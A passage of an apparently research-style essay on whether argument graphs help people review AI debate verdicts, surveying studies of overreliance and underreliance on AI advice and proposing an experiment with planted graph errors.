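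*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which many people already have firm views. Among judges whose views matched the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate, but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after arguments from one adviser who was right half the time.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. If so, debate would suit questions about software, where the debaters can read code and logs that the reviewer has not seen. However, it is easy to improve on a system that is right half the time, and no team would deploy one.

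### Reviewers who already know the AI's answer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic case, in which participants knew the AI's answer, or could ask for it, and knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes, in this case that the AI is probably right.

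In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they gave an answer, questioned an early GPT-3.5 model in a chat window, and then answered again. The model's answer was right for three of each person's four questions. Before the conversation, half the participants also read LLM-written arguments for both possible answers.

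Participants' final answers were 71% accurate, significantly below the model's 75%. The model was wrong in 192 cases, and participants' final answers were right in 72 of them, so h was about 38%. The overall accuracy implies that participants rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, which is f. With p = 0.75 and that h, review would have helped only if f had been below 12.5%.

Even this h is an overestimate. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model itself switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. The other 12 were mostly accidents, such as clicking the wrong answer. Getting models to contradict themselves may also stop working as they become more consistent.

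Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly change overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without, but it made participants more accurate when the model was wrong. This second result is the most encouraging one for argument graphs, which also contain both sides, although it comes from a comparison the researchers had not planned.

The second study gave reviewers much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and its reasoning. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4 and ranked by priority.

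The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Ten people who did the research without any AI answer also averaged 73%. With or without the list, research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Offering the last 39 people a bonus of $15 for almost every right answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it.

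A reviewer of the patch could easily make this mistake with the graph in which the extractor wrongly recorded g, about last night's load test, as an answer to f. She finds g's words in the transcript and trusts the verdict more, but she has not checked the attack g→f, which is where the error is.

Pointing reviewers to particular steps may still help, even though GPT-4's list failed. Experts thought that only about 40% of its suggestions would lead non-experts in a useful direction. A program can find which attacks matter to the computation without guessing, by removing each one and recomputing the verdict. The reviewer would still have to judge those attacks, and a 20-minute search for the rules of surgery or Lojban grammar was probably not enough for many participants to do that.

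### Trusting the AI too much or too little

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. According to Recchia and colleagues, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better than the people, but it beat both when the people were better. Working together tended to hurt performance on decision tasks and improve it on content creation. The studies from 2022 and 2023, taken on their own, showed no overall effect.

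People who are less accurate than the system tend to overturn too many right verdicts for the errors they catch. AI debate is meant for questions where the AI knows more than the judge, so this less favourable finding is the relevant one. But most of these experiments predate current models, and none tested debate with computed verdicts.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found more underreliance than overreliance where people and AI disagreed. They combined 10 datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI contradicted their first answer, people switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where the AI was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where they were right.

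Explanations did not reliably help reviewers catch more errors. In the one dataset with expert dermatologists, people who saw an explanation were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's advice.

The content of an explanation seems to affect which mistake people make. A one-sided case is likely to increase overreliance, as the adviser did in the study by Carro and colleagues. Arguments for both answers can reduce overreliance. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, talking to the model multiplied the odds that people gave to its answer by about 5, but only by about 3 if they had read both sides. Reading both sides also made their probabilities less accurate, because the model's answer was usually right.

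It is unclear whether a dispute tree is closer to the one-sided or the two-sided kind. It includes the opponent's objections, but in a tree that explains acceptance the proponent always replies last, so a reader may just see every objection defeated. Showing only the replies, such as c and g without the dispute over the lock, would be close to the one-sided case.

### Which verdicts to review, and when to show them

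Reviewing only close calls can protect right verdicts from being overturned. Suppose 80% of verdicts are clear and 20% are close calls, and that 97.5% of the clear verdicts and 60% of the close calls are right. Overall accuracy is then 90%. If reviewers correct half of the wrong verdicts they check (h = 0.5) and overturn 10% of the right ones (f = 0.1), checking every verdict lowers accuracy to 86%, but checking only the close calls raises it to about 93%.

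Systems differ in how well they allow this. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI agents that audit patient records, with some audits accepted automatically and the rest sent to a clinician. Alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's errors were easier to single out.

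In a weighted argument graph, a strength near the threshold is an obvious sign of a close call, but it would not catch every serious mistake. With g→f wrongly recorded, the strength of a (the patch is safe) is 0.557, close to the threshold of 0.5. If the seven other arguments had base scores of 0.95, the strength of a would be about 0.66, and the same mistake could escape review. A team using the grounded semantics would need another signal, such as the number of attacks that would each overturn the verdict if removed alone.

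Reviewers could also decide before they see the verdict. Berger and colleagues tested this by recombining existing judgments. If a person and the AI independently agreed, their answer was final. Otherwise, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than giving people the AI's advice, but it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

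People were about 10 points more accurate with the method than with ordinary advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. The method improved average accuracy because the AI was usually right, but people caught fewer of the AI's errors, which is a serious drawback for safety. If missing an error is more than about three times as bad as overturning a right answer, ordinary advice would have been the better choice.

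### What a graph might add, and what it might hide

The wrong attack g→f is a good test of whether graphs help reviewers. A reviewer who has only the transcript and the verdict must look for a fault without knowing where it might be or what follows from it.

People do this badly when there is a lot to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 exam answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. With the graph, the reviewer of the patch can start with g→f, because the verdict depends on it. If the system links this attack to its source, she only needs to read the sentence in which the debater offered to test the patch, and doesn't need to understand threads or locks.

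The graph may also prevent a mistaken overturn. Suppose the patch is safe, but she finds that the thread behind h is still running. Without the graph, she might reject the patch because one of the reasons given for it was false. If she removes h→b and the system recomputes, she will see that the lock still answers the objection about shared memory. Preventing mistaken overturns could matter more than catching extra errors, since at p = 0.9 a one-point fall in f is worth as much as a nine-point rise in h.

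There are also good reasons to expect harm. A wrong graph looks just like a correct one, and a reviewer may take a formally computed verdict to mean that someone has already checked the inputs. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but cannot do so. A reviewer who can click on every attack but never sees the transcript would be in that position.

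She may also be unable to judge the decisive argument. If the question is whether last night's test used realistic traffic, the graph can direct her to g→f but can't help her assess it. She can then defer to the system and catch nothing, or follow her instinct and risk overturning correct verdicts. At this point, someone who knows how the team tests software is more useful than a better explanation.

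Reviewers who check the marked attacks also have less time to search for missing ones. Suppose 40% of wrong verdicts come from misrecorded attacks and 60% from objections that the graph leaves out, and reviewers without a graph catch 40% of each. With a graph, they might catch 80% of the first kind but only 10% of the second, because they no longer read the whole transcript. h would then fall from 40% to 38%, but a study that planted only misrecorded attacks would show it rising from 40% to 80%.

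I expect graphs to help most when the decisive step is a recorded fact, such as what a debater wrote or which build a test used, and the reviewer can open the record in one click. I don't expect much benefit when the dispute depends on expertise the reviewer lacks.

### An experiment that would settle it

An experiment could randomly assign reviewers to four conditions:

- The transcript and the computed verdict, with no explanation.
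- The same, with an ordinary summary by an LLM of why the claim was accepted or rejected.
- The transcript and verdict with a dispute tree, where each attack links to its passage in the transcript and the decisive attacks are marked.
- The same tree, with controls for removing an attack or adding an argument and recomputing the verdict.

The summary should take about as long to read as the tree, so that the comparison separates the effect of the graph from the effect of having any explanation. ArgLLM-App, by Dejl and colleagues, could be a starting point for the fourth condition, but it would need to display a debate transcript and let users delete attacks.

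The debates should concern claims whose truth the researchers know independently of the debate, such as whether an old patch worked. Otherwise, the study could measure only whether the verdict matched the debate. The researchers would then plant errors in some of the graphs. Versions of the patch debate show the kinds of cases they would need.

| What is wrong with the graph | The patch is really | Computed verdict | Correct response |
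|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Safe | Safe | Keep the verdict |
| It contains g→f, but nobody answered f | Unsafe | Safe | Overturn it |
| It omits an objection that the load test crashed | Unsafe | Safe | Overturn it |
| It omits g→f, although g did answer f | Safe | Not safe | Overturn it |
| It contains h→b, but h did not answer b | Safe | Safe | Keep the verdict |

The last case matters because a reviewer can find a real error and still be wrong to overturn the verdict. Some debates should also have a faithful graph but include an argument that a log shows to be false, to test whether reviewers look beyond the transcript. Half the reviewers should be engineers, and half should be people who don't know the code.

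The main measures would be h (calculated separately for each kind of error), f, and the time spent on each case. Reviewers should also state why they overturned a verdict. *Beyond Accuracy* counts a "right-reason hit" only if the overseer identifies what was wrong. The same rule would distinguish reviewers who found the false g→f from those who were only generally suspicious.

Reviewers who become more suspicious of all verdicts can seem to have improved, because they catch more of the wrong ones. Suppose an explanation raises h from 50% to 70% and f from 10% to 22%. Signal detection theory, which *Beyond Accuracy* also uses, separates the ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones (d′) from the willingness to reject (c). Here d′ stays at about 1.3, so the reviewers reject more readily but are no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. At p = 0.9, accuracy after review would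 fall from 86% to 77%.

If each person reviewed 12 debates, three with wrong verdicts, about 60 people per condition would give the study an 80% chance of detecting a rise in h from 35% to 50%, or in f from 5% to 10%. The study would actually need more people, because judgments by the same person or about the same debate are not independent, and still more to compare engineers with non-engineers. Reviewers who know that a quarter of the verdicts are wrong may also overturn verdicts more readily than they would at work. A follow-up study in which only a tenth of the verdicts are wrong would show whether h and f stay the same when errors are rarer, as they would be with a better system.

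The comparison should account for time, because a reviewer who spends ten minutes studying a tree could have spent them reading the transcript or the test log. If reviewers caught as many wrong verdicts with the LLM's summary as with the tree in the same time, a team would have little reason to show them a graph, although it might still use one to compute the verdict. If the tree helped only when reviewers could remove attacks and recompute the verdict, developers should work on contestation before improving how the tree looks.
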